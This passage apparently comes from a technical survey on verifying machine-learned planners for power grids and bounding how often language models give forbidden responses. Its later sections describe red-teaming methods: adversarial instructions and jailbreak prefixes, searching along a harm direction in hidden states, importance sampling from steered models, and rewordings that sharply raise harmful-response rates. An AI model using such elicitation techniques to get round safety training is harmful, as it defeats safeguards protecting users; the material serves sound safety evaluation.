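The neural network for the 57-bus grid now provably overloads no line anywhere in the domain, but the networks for the other three grids have no such guarantee. A possible voltage error of 35% is far too high for an operator to accept, and Giraud and colleagues concede that it may need to fall further before wide use. Narrowing the domain almost eliminates the power networks' violations, but the voltage networks' bounds stay loose even on very small domains because of the nonlinear formulas.

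Giraud and colleagues note that software can cut a generator setting back to its limit, but nobody can set the flow on a line directly. Cutting back one generator changes the flows, so the proven bound on the lines wouldn't automatically apply to the corrected plan.

The verification also doesn't check whether each place receives the power it needs. With the power network, the conventional program balances supply and demand exactly, but the voltage network can produce voltages that imply a different demand from the real one. On the 793-bus grid, the voltage network matched individual loads to only 84.9% on average with the new training, down from 89.5% without it. The match over the whole grid was 98.7% because the errors partly cancel. A planner who read only that all the generator, voltage and line limits had proven bounds could miss these mismatches.

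### Foundation models for grids

Each of the networks above works for one grid with fixed wiring. *LUMINA* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that are trained on several grids and then produce plans for new ones. The paper calls these models foundation models because they transfer between grids, although they are far smaller than large language models.

The researchers compared eight kinds of graph neural network, which pass information along the connections of a grid. They trained the networks on data from a collection of ten grids with 300,000 solved problems each. They measured the squared error between the model's plan and the solver's, and the total size of the constraint violations, adjusted for grid size. Neither metric measures how much more the model's plan costs than the solver's.

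Penalising constraint violations during training greatly reduced the violation score on grids the model had not seen. A model trained on grids with 30 and 57 buses and tested on a 118-bus grid scored 12.26 with ordinary training and 0.91 when training also increased the penalty for constraints that the model kept breaking. When the model was trained on the 30-bus and 118-bus grids and tested on the 57-bus grid, the score fell from 1.48 to 0.02, but the error relative to the solver's plan fell only from 5.63 to 5.23. A model can therefore learn to respect a new grid's constraints much better while its plans remain about as far from the best one.

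Training on several grids also shortens training on a new one. For a 500-bus grid, a pretrained model reached the same level of violations as a model trained from scratch in about a sixth of the training steps. Its final violation score was only 3% lower, however, and still well above zero.

All the models got worse as demand rose, with errors and violations concentrated at high demand. Models that treat every grid component the same way deteriorated sharply, while those with separate weights for each type of component, such as generators and loads, deteriorated less. Errors also tended to be larger at buses with more connections (correlation 0.51).

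Li and colleagues recommend sending high-demand cases and highly connected buses to a conventional solver for checking. Highly connected buses are part of the grid at every hour, so checking them too would require running the solver much more often than checking only high-demand cases.

Li and colleagues do not prove that any plan will be feasible, and they say that safety-critical decisions need stronger guarantees. They consider the models useful for sorting through scenarios and for giving conventional solvers a good starting point. Kemabonta and colleagues likewise measured how often GridSFM's plans overloaded lines but did not establish a worst case.

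Proving a worst case for a model of this kind would be harder than for the networks of Venzke and colleagues. The wiring of the grid is also an input, so a prover has to specify which grids the proof covers as well as which demands. Some of the models also use attention, which is difficult to bound. Chen and colleagues leave exact verification of optimality for transformers, among other designs, to future research.

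### A plan with its own certificate

An operator can ask for evidence about each plan as it arrives, instead of proving something about all possible plans. Suppose a model proposes 90 MW from the cheap station and 60 MW from the expensive one, at a cost of 2,700. The operator wants to know how much cheaper the best plan could be without finding that plan.

Let g₁ be the output of the cheap station and g₂ that of the expensive one. Any feasible plan has g₁ + g₂ = 150, so for any price λ its cost is

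10g₁ + 30g₂ = 150λ + (10 − λ)g₁ + (30 − λ)g₂.

With λ = 30, this is 4,500 − 20g₁. The cheap station can't produce more than 100 MW, so no feasible plan costs less than 4,500 − 2,000 = 2,500. The proposed plan therefore costs at most 200 more than the best one, or 8% of the lower bound.

With λ = 20, the cost is 3,000 − 10g₁ + 10g₂. This is lowest when g₁ is 100 and g₂ is 0, which gives a bound of 2,000. The bound is looser because those two outputs don't add up to 150, but it is still valid. Any price gives a valid bound, and a badly chosen one only makes the plan look worse than it is, so a neural network can suggest the price without having to be trusted. Mathematicians call such prices dual variables and the resulting bounds dual bounds.

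Klamkin and colleagues trained one network to output plans and another to output prices for power and for each line's capacity. Simple formulas adjust the plan to match total demand and complete the set of prices. Training reduces the gap between the plan's cost and the bound, so it doesn't require solutions from a solver.

In use, the software computes the gap for every plan. If the gap is within the user's chosen tolerance, such as 1%, it returns the plan. Otherwise, it passes the problem to a conventional solver. Every plan the combined system returns is therefore within that tolerance of the best cost, whatever the quality of the networks.

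On the 9,241-bus grid, the combined system was 64 times as fast as the solver alone at a tolerance of 0.5%, 925 times as fast at 1% and 1,113 times as fast at 2%. The networks alone are about 1,111 times as fast as the solver, so nearly every plan must have passed at 2%. These networks had been trained for a 1% tolerance. On a 1,354-bus grid, with networks trained in the same way, the system was 1,783 times as fast as the solver alone at 1% but only 1.9 times as fast at 0.5%, because the solver had to do about half of the work.

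Unlike a statistical guarantee, this one doesn't assume that future demand will resemble the test data. If demand changes in ways the networks handle badly, more plans fail the check and the system slows down, but the plans it returns are still within the tolerance. An operator who needs an answer by a deadline would still want to know how often the solver will be needed, and can learn this only from tests.

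The certificate applies to the linear version of the problem. It covers cost, which Klamkin and colleagues define to include a large penalty for overloaded lines. A certified plan could therefore still overload a line slightly, so the operator has to check the flows separately.

The full AC problem has no such simple bound because it is nonlinear. *Optimization Learning* (2025) describes replacing it with a convex relaxation, an easier problem that allows every feasible plan and some infeasible ones, and training a network to output prices for the relaxation. The cheapest plan in the relaxation can't cost more than the cheapest feasible plan, so a lower bound on the cost of the first is also a lower bound on the cost of the second. *PGLearn* (2025), a collection of data and software for this research, includes both plans and prices for two simpler versions of the problem, so that others can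 train such networks.

The relaxation makes the certificate less precise. If the best real plan costs 1,000 and the best relaxed plan costs 990, the certificate cannot rule out that even a perfect plan is about 1% too expensive. *Tightening optimality gap with confidence through conformal prediction* (2025) uses statistical methods to narrow the gap between the two networks' values, but the guarantee then holds at a stated confidence instead of with certainty.

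A plan can also cost almost the same as the best one and still be far from it. If the two stations cost 29.90 and 30 per MWh, the best plan is still 100 and 50, which costs 4,490. The plan 50 and 100 costs 4,495, only 0.1% more, although both stations are 50 MW away from their best settings. With the original costs, moving 1 MW from the cheap station to the expensive one adds 20 to the cost, so a gap of at most 200 means that neither station is more than 10 MW from its best setting.

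### Optimisation problems in words

People also give optimisation problems to language models, for example by listing addresses and asking for the shortest delivery round. Judging the answers requires knowing how many are feasible and how close those are to the optimum. Suppose one model's rounds include every address in only 40 of 100 problems, but those 40 rounds are all the shortest possible. Another model's rounds include every address in 95 problems, and those 95 are on average 3% longer than the shortest possible. Comparing only the feasible answers would rank the first model higher, even though it fails on 60 of the 100 problems.

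A certificate can also limit how much longer a single proposed round trip is than the shortest one. Removing one leg from a round trip leaves a path that connects all the addresses, so no round trip can be shorter than the shortest network of roads that connects them. A standard algorithm finds the length of that network quickly. If the network is 80 km long and the language model proposes a round trip of 100 km, that trip is at most 25% longer than the shortest one. The true excess may be much smaller, but finding it can take far more computation.

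A language model can also translate the request into a program for a conventional solver, which then guarantees an optimal solution to the problem as written in the program. Suppose someone asks for the cheapest plan for the two stations and mentions that the cheap one must stay below 80 MW during repairs. If the language model leaves out this condition, the solver assigns 100 MW to the cheap station and 50 MW to the other, and correctly proves that the problem it received has no cheaper plan. The proof does not show that the plan is infeasible for the real stations, so someone has to compare the program with the original request.

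## Bounding the probability of a forbidden response to one prompt

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree that starts from the prompt. Each branch adds one token, and a path ends when the model produces a stop token. One forward pass at any point gives the exact probability of every branch leaving it. After exploring part of the tree, we can therefore calculate the total probability of the unexplored part, which is enough to compute sound bounds on the probability of a forbidden response.

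Suppose a prompt asks a yes-or-no question, and a checker accepts only responses that answer yes. The first forward pass gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, "no" 0.2 and all other tokens together 0.1. Two more passes show that the response ends after "yes" with probability 0.9 and after "no" with probability about 1.

The complete response "yes" has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the checker accepts it. The complete response "no" has a probability of 0.2, and the checker rejects it. The remaining 0.17 belongs to responses that the checker hasn't seen. Of this, 0.07 belongs to longer responses that begin with "yes", such as "yes, but not today", and 0.1 to responses that begin with another token, such as "Certainly". If the checker rejected all of them, the probability of an acceptable response would be 0.63. If it accepted all of them, it would be 0.80. The true value must lie between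 these two numbers. In general,

lower bound = total probability of the responses the checker has accepted,

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the responses the checker has rejected.

Further passes can only bring these bounds closer together.

### The most probable branch first

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote a program, BEAVER, that explores the tree in order of probability. It keeps a list of unfinished texts and unchecked finished responses. At each step, it takes the most probable item from the list. If the item is a finished response, the checker tests it, which needs no forward pass. If it is an unfinished text, BEAVER runs one forward pass and adds the text's continuations to the list. A user can stop the program after any step and still have valid bounds.

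The user also sets a tolerance, ε, and BEAVER stops when no item on the list has a probability above ε. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one text per forward pass can reach a given tolerance in fewer passes. Any such method has to run a pass on every unfinished text with a probability above ε, or that text will stay on its list. BEAVER runs passes on exactly these texts. If one of them isn't on the list yet, some beginning of it is, and that beginning is at least as probable because adding a token never makes a text more probable. A text with a probability below ε therefore can't reach the top of the list while any text above ε still needs a pass.

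The tolerance limits how many passes BEAVER needs. Texts of the same length are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most 1, and fewer than 1,000 of them can each have a probability above 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than 32,000 passes for responses of up to 32 tokens. But the tolerance doesn't limit the gap between the bounds, because a thousand items with a probability of 0.0005 each could all stay on the list and leave a gap of 0.5.

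With a vocabulary of around 150,000 tokens, the list would soon become unmanageable. At each step, BEAVER keeps only the most probable tokens, stopping at 99% of the probability or 500 tokens, whichever comes first. It treats everything discarded as possibly acceptable, so the upper bound remains sound.

With the risk threshold of 0.9 described earlier, a prompt is risky if its upper bound is below 0.9, safe if its lower bound is at least 0.9, and open otherwise. The yes-or-no prompt above is risky because its upper bound is 0.80.

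For some properties, the checker can reject an unfinished text because nothing that follows could make it acceptable. In one toy example, a model writes computer commands, and the checker rejects any response that contains "rm", which deletes files, or "chmod", which changes who may use them. If BEAVER checks only complete responses, it needs eight passes and ends with bounds of 0.58 and 0.91, so the prompt is open. If it rejects these commands as soon as they appear, it needs five passes, the upper bound falls to 0.83, and the prompt is risky.

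### Results for five models

In the 2026 revision of their study, Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks:

- **Privacy.** The prompt gives the email addresses of five people from the Enron archive and then names a sixth person. A response is forbidden if it contains any address on the list mentioned earlier.
- **Insecure code.** The model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line that a security benchmark labels insecure. A set of 64 pattern-matching rules decides whether the new code is insecure.
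- **Toxicity.** The model continues a provocative sentence opening, and the Detoxify classifier judges the result.

Each task has 300 prompts, which combine one of these requests with instructions that push the model to misbehave, for example by asking for swear words. The results therefore describe models under attack. The researchers capped responses at 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks, and treated a response that reached the cap as complete. They used a tolerance of 0.01 for privacy and 0.001 for the others. The table shows how many prompts were risky, safe and open.

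| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

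The models differ most on toxicity, where Qwen3-4B has by far the fewest risky prompts. For insecure code, it has about as many as most other models, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

So many prompts remain open partly because of the threshold. BEAVER can label a prompt risky after finding forbidden responses with a total probability of just over 0.1, but to label it safe, it has to find acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.9, which is difficult when a model can write acceptable code, or refuse a request, in thousands of slightly different ways.

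The probability is easier to bound for privacy prompts because an address is short and the models concentrate their probability on a few candidates. On average, each model outputs a listed address about half the time. Some of these may be guesses, since a model can often infer an address from the pattern in the five examples, and the checker counts a correct guess as a leak.

On average, BEAVER needed 19 forward passes and 3.5 seconds for a privacy prompt, about 1,140 passes and 133 seconds for a coding prompt, and about 540 passes and 123 seconds for a toxicity prompt. These times are for 32 prompts running at once, so all 300 prompts of a task took less than 25 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, or on two for the largest model. Detoxify took 73% of the time in the toxicity task because BEAVER runs it after every new token.

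A smaller tolerance settles more prompts but takes many more passes. On the coding task, Qwen3-4B had 176 open prompts after an average of 219 passes at a tolerance of 0.01. It had 143 after 1,161 passes at 0.001, and 99 after 6,126 passes at 0.0001.

### Comparison with sampling

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a program that samples complete responses and adds the exact probability of each new one to the accepted or rejected total. The sampling program's bounds are also sound, but they tighten more slowly. On toxicity, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On insecure code, it found 1.2 times as many with two thirds of the passes. On privacy, the two programs gave nearly the same results, but the sampling program used 13 times as many passes.

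The sampling program has to generate a whole response each time, even if it has drawn the same one before. Early rejection probably explains much of the difference on toxicity. When BEAVER rejects an abusive opening, it adds the probability of every response that starts that way to the rejected total. The sampling program adds only the probability of the one 32-token response it drew, which may be extremely small.

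Testers usually count the acceptable responses in a sample. The budget of 2,500 passes is enough for at least 78 responses of up to 32 tokens. If 20 of the 78 were acceptable, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that the true probability of an acceptable response is below 0.4, which is far below 0.9. Counting would therefore also identify most of the prompts on which a model is usually toxic. BEAVER adds certainty about the bounds, subject to the rounding differences described earlier. In repeated runs on Qwen3-4B with the same settings, three to six of the 300 verdicts changed because the server returned slightly different token probabilities.

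### From one prompt to many

The 300 prompts for each task are random draws from a larger set of 4,096 to 10,000 combinations of requests and hostile instructions. Wadhwa and colleagues could therefore use the number of risky prompts to compute a confidence interval for the share of the whole set that is risky. With 95% confidence for each model separately, they found the following:

- On privacy, at least 42% of the prompts are risky for every model.
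- On insecure code, at least 27% are risky for every model, and at least 46% for Llama-3.3-70B.
- On toxicity, at least 14% are risky for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. For the other three models, the figure is between 83% and 90%.

The paper's introduction gives 42% for all tasks and models, but the detailed results support that figure only for privacy. The calculation counts open prompts as not risky, so the true shares may be higher. The shares also depend on the researchers' collection of hostile instructions and could be very different with another collection.

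### Answers that depart from the reasoning

People may judge whether a reasoning model's answer is safe by reading the reasoning before it. Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether this works for two such models. They sampled 50 reasoning traces for each of ten prompts per task, added each trace to its prompt, and used BEAVER to bound the probability of an acceptable answer.

On toxicity, the answers mostly followed the reasoning. When the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, BEAVER proved the answer risky in 6 of 103 cases for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 9 of 301 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. But it proved few of the other answers safe. For the Qwen3 model, it could prove only one answer safe, probably because a refusal can take many forms.

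On insecure code, the answer was provably risky in 11 of 49 cases (22%) and 80 of 164 cases (49%) where the code drafted in the reasoning had passed the checker. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft stopped before the line that the benchmark labels insecure, and the answer then supplied that line. These cases don't show the models reasoning one way and acting another, but reading the reasoning would still have missed the danger.

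The verdict also depended on which reasoning the model happened to produce. For the DeepSeek model, nine of the ten coding prompts were risky after some pieces of reasoning and safe after others.

### Searching for harm

BEAVER reaches improbable responses last, so it can take a very long time to find a rare harmful one. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for such responses directly. For each prompt, they collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses from an unrestricted model. They average the model's hidden states for each group and take the difference between the averages as a direction associated with harm. Their program then extends fairly probable texts whose hidden states point in that direction. When the checker finds a text harmful, the program adds the text's probability to a running total.

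If the direction is a poor guide to harm, the search will be less productive, but the total will still be a lower bound on the probability of harm because it adds up only the known probabilities of harmful texts.

In one experiment, researchers asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. At temperature 1, ordinary sampling found no harmful response, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of one. The search proved that this probability was at least four in ten million. It also produces examples of harmful responses, which developers can use in further training. For a similar prompt, it found that Phi-4 could begin its response with the unlikely token "IAA" and then name the ingredients.

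A model can produce harmful responses often even when the proven lower bound is tiny. When Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for ways to rob a bank, the checker classed 8.6% of the sampled responses as harmful at one setting, but the search proved a lower bound of only about four in a billion. The bound was so low because the model can word a harmful response in an enormous number of ways, and the search had found only a few of them.

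A lower bound on the probability of harm can therefore prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because any response in the unexplored part of the tree may be harmful. To prove safety, a program must also add up the probabilities of acceptable responses until little probability remains unaccounted for. BEAVER does this, whereas a search aimed at harm uses its computation to look for harmful responses.

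Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 prompts per task, using their own implementation of the search. On toxicity, the search proved 20 prompts risky for Gemma-3-12B, while BEAVER proved 47. The search also found fewer risky prompts in the other three comparisons. This test favours BEAVER because a prompt counts as risky only if the total probability of forbidden responses exceeds 10%, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer forbidden responses.

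### Long responses, other settings and the checker

All these methods have trouble with long responses. If three tokens are plausible at every step, there are about 1.9 quadrillion responses of 32 tokens. Even if a model is very predictable and gives its preferred token a probability of 0.9 at every step, as in the earlier example, the most probable text has a probability below 0.001 after 66 tokens. If all the model's responses are longer than this, BEAVER will stop at that tolerance before it completes any of them, and the lower bound will still be 0. BEAVER could still prove such a prompt risky if the checker rejected enough responses early on, but it could not prove the prompt safe.

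The verdicts in the table hold for temperature 1 and can change considerably under other settings. Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the coding task for Qwen3-4B with a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20, which remove most of the unlikely responses. The number of safe prompts rose from 53 to 189 and the number of open prompts fell from 144 to 9, while the number of risky prompts hardly changed. When the software always took the most probable token, 215 prompts were safe, 85 were risky and none were open. An operator who uses fixed settings can get tighter bounds with less computation by verifying the model under those settings.

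BEAVER needs the next-token probabilities at every point it explores. Outsiders can therefore use it on open-weight models, but only the developer can use it on most commercial models. Bounds for open-weight models are useful because anyone who downloads the weights can remove external filters. A buyer can also recompute the bounds instead of trusting the developer's figures.

The bounds are meaningful only to the extent that the checker classifies responses correctly. In an earlier set of 318 toxicity prompts, 243 were risky for Llama-3.1-8B when Detoxify scores above 0.4 counted as toxic, and 201 were risky when the cutoff was 0.8. Nazeri and colleagues used word lists for most of their prompts. Their list for the bank-robbery prompt includes "gun", so a response that merely warned against carrying a gun would count as harmful.

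### Models with small trees

Computing the probability that a system reaches a certain state is a standard problem in probabilistic model checking. Engineers describe the system as a set of states with known probabilities of moving from one to another, and a program called a model checker computes this probability. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, applied this to text by treating every partial response as a state. To limit the number of states, their tool follows only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a chosen number of tokens or a chosen total probability, and groups the rest into a single state that it doesn't explore.

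The probabilities the tool computes are exact for the tree it keeps, but that tree may leave out most of the responses. If the tool keeps 90% of the probability at each step, only 35% is left after ten tokens. Even if it then computes a probability of 0 for biased text, the other 65% could still contain some.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) solves this problem by adding the unexplored probability to the upper bound, as BEAVER does. The paper tests the method on a small GPT-2 model, with four layers and a vocabulary of 53 tokens, that plans how to manufacture a part. Each plan should start with one operation that shapes the part, such as casting, and any finishing operations should come last.

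One version of this model produced the right plan for every part in the test set when it always took the most probable token. But it also assigned more than 9% of its probability to plans that this way of decoding never produces. Random sampling would sometimes produce one of these plans, and no one could tell this from the perfect test score. Some of these plans may be good alternatives, but in versions trained on very little data, the most probable of them put the operations in the wrong order.

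The trees shrank as the model became more certain, from an average of 934 states after training on 1% of the data to 16 after training on 10%. There are only 7,840 possible part descriptions, whereas no complete list of prompts exists for a general chatbot. Spieker and colleagues could therefore check every description they hadn't used for training or validation, instead of estimating from a sample how many parts the model handles well.

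### Actions in a small environment

A model that chooses actions may also face only a limited number of situations. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) checks five models with up to about 7 billion parameters in three simple games. The tool describes the current situation in a prompt, and the model replies with an action. The tool then looks up which situations can follow and how probable each one is, and repeats this for every new situation until none are left. A model checker uses these situations and probabilities to compute the exact probability of failure. The random seeds were fixed so that the same prompt always led to the same action, so all the randomness comes from the game.

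In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid of 16 squares, four of which are holes. A move goes in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Four of the models had a 96% to 98% probability of falling into a hole, compared with 18% for a conventional program trained on the game. The fifth model, Mistral, had a probability of 0, but it could reach only four situations. Any route to the goal passes through at least seven squares, so Mistral could never reach it. A complete specification would also have to require a reasonable chance of reaching the goal.

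In a taxi game, three models were certain to run out of fuel and two were certain not to. One of those two, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, gave unusable replies in two of its six situations. The tool has to handle such replies, for example by substituting a default action, so the result applies to the model and the tool together.

In a stock-market game, Llama-3.2-3B went bankrupt with a probability of 15%, and the three other models whose checks finished never did. The DeepSeek model writes long reasoning before each action, and its check hadn't finished after five hours.

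Exact results of this kind require a correct and complete description of the environment, including all its probabilities. The model must also choose each action from the current situation alone, without remembering earlier steps. If an agent keeps a record of its conversation or browses the web, almost every step produces a new prompt, so there are too many situations to list.

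## Testing over many prompts and estimating rare failures

A statistical guarantee about many prompts depends on testing a random sample of them, and the sample size limits how strong the guarantee can be. The guarantee assumes that the test prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in use.

### What a clean test supports

Let p be the failure rate, the probability that a randomly drawn prompt gets a bad response. The probability that n independent prompts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test, the tester can reject every failure rate at which such a result would have had a probability below 5%. The highest rate that remains satisfies

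(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Prompts tested, all clean | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day this allows at a million queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

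A clean test can't show whether the true failure rate is far below the limit. If one prompt in 100,000 fails, a test of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of finding no failures. A service with a million queries a day would then average ten failures a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day. At the same failure rate, a billion queries would produce an average of 10,000 failures.

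Butler and Finelli described this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They argued that testing can't establish the failure rates people expect of software such as flight controls. A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one per billion flight hours. To support that with 95% confidence, a tester would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 342 years. They also argued that redundancy doesn't avoid the problem, because showing that two versions of a program fail independently takes just as much testing.

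Collecting three million short responses from a language model is much easier than collecting three billion flight hours, but judging them is harder than collecting them. If the checker misses half of all failures, the tester needs twice as many prompts for the same bound. If it wrongly flags one good response in 10,000, three million responses produce 300 false alarms, and someone has to examine each one before reporting that the test found no failures.

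### When some prompts fail

A test with failures still supports a bound, by a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If k of n prompts fail, the upper limit is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have had a probability of 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. With k = 0, this is the formula for a clean test. For 1,000 prompts, the limit rises from 0.30% with no failures to 0.47% with one, 1.05% with five and 1.69% with ten. The method requires no assumption about why prompts fail or how the model works.

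Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which also gives a lower limit and splits the 5% between the two ends. After a test with no failures, its upper limit is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n.

Only prompts on which the failure could have happened count towards n. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the bound to language models that screen messages for attacks, and computes the limit on missed attacks from the malicious examples alone. If a test set has 10,000 messages but only 100 attacks, catching all 100 supports the claim that the model misses at most 3% of attacks.

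Choosing the best of several candidates can also invalidate the bound. If 20 versions of a screening prompt all have a miss rate right at the limit, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass by luck. The same paper uses separate sets of examples for generating candidate prompts, for certifying and choosing among them, and for the final evaluation.

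A tester may also want to see every common type of output, for example to count the ways a model fails. *GENCTRL* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample size for this. If there are N possible types, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) samples are enough to see every type with probability at least p, with confidence 1 − δ, as long as the number of samples is also at least N. For p = 1% and 95% confidence, that is 299 samples for one type and 528 for ten.

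### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Ordinary test sets are fixed lists of prompts, and it is often unclear what larger set they represent. A group at the University of Illinois instead defines a distribution of prompts, draws a sample from it and reports confidence limits for the whole distribution. When a program generates the prompts, they are independent by construction, and anyone with the program can draw new ones.

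Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* to test whether a model responds in a biased way when prompts differ in the demographic group they mention. They put a random prefix in front of each prompt. The prefix is made of random tokens, a mixture of jailbreaks (texts that people wrote to get round a model's safety training), or a jailbreak with slight changes to the numbers that represent it inside the model.

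The group first applied the approach to questions about a given text in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024). A later paper, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, draws its prompts from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. A graph might link a drug to a protein and the protein to a disease. The program would pick such a path, turn it into a question that requires both facts, and add distracting text or replace names with synonyms. The certificate bounds the probability that the model answers a random prompt of this kind correctly. Chaudhary and colleagues report that this natural noise exposed previously unknown weaknesses.

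*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to conversations. It defines distributions over whole conversations and bounds the probability of a catastrophic response, because fixed sequences of attack prompts cover very few of the possible conversations.

The samples can be fairly small. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying systems built on language models, includes a medical question-answering example with 1,000 samples and a safety test for a model that also processes images with 200, both at 95% confidence. If a model answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, the two-sided interval would run from 88.0% to 91.8%. A clean result on 200 samples would still allow a failure rate of about 1.5%. Such tests can show that a model fails often, or rank models whose rates are far apart, but they can't support a claim about rare failures. (For privacy,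 *Lumos* has an example that uses BEAVER's bounds for each prompt instead of a sampled response.)

A certificate applies only to the distribution of prompts that the program generates, which may be very different from what users type. A model that fails on 40% of prompts with random jailbreak prefixes has a weakness that an attacker could use, but that figure doesn't predict how often the model fails for ordinary customers.

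### Forecasting from the worst test prompts

A test that samples one response per prompt records only whether that response was bad. Two prompts can both pass even if one is much more likely to produce a bad response when sampled again.

Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another language model judged the responses, so some of those counted as harmful may have been harmless. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for about 63% of requests, even if every response were harmless.

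Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. They call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, P. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log P),

which rises as P rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If one prompt in n has a score of at least ψ, then for large n

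log(1/n) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, one prompt in 10,000 will reach 10⁻², and one in 100,000 will reach 10⁻¹. Someone who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 test prompts would probably have seen no failures, yet the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to fail one time in ten.

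To test the method, researchers used a version of Claude without safety training to write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested for a specific sentence containing harmful instructions, because a single forward pass gives its probability. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability (the probability that a request produces this sentence) among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

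The forecasts by Jones and colleagues were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The direction of an error also matters to a developer. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

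A model can word dangerous instructions in many ways, so a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any response containing a telltale keyword. The test required sampling at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 requests. Forecasts of the worst request's probability of producing such a response were off by 0.17 on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether that probability would exceed one half.

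They also forecast the probability of at least one harmful response across a set of requests when each request gets a single response. This probability can be high even if no single request is likely to produce a harmful response. For example, if 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing one, the probability that at least one does is 86%.

### Making rare failures common

The forecasts need an elicitation probability for each prompt, and sampling is an expensive way to estimate a small one. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They draw responses from a second model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the difference. If p(s) is the probability of response s under the model they want to test and q(s) its probability under the second model, the estimate is

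the average over sampled responses of [p(s)/q(s)] × h(s),

where h(s) is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the second model's responses are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less probable under the original model. The estimate is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 responses contains about 250 harmful ones, while 500 responses from the original model would probably contain none.

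They make the second model by shifting the original model's hidden state along a direction associated with harmful responses, the same kind of direction that Nazeri and colleagues use to guide their search. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach similar estimates, but it requires access to the model's weights.

Because these estimates required less computation, they could be used to measure how much wording matters. Grok-3 reworded 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to deceive the model being tested. Qwen2.5-7B had an estimated two in 10,000 chance of responding harmfully to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?", but a 45% chance with the worst of the 25 rewordings. For Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording of a request therefore can't be assumed to hold for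 other wordings.

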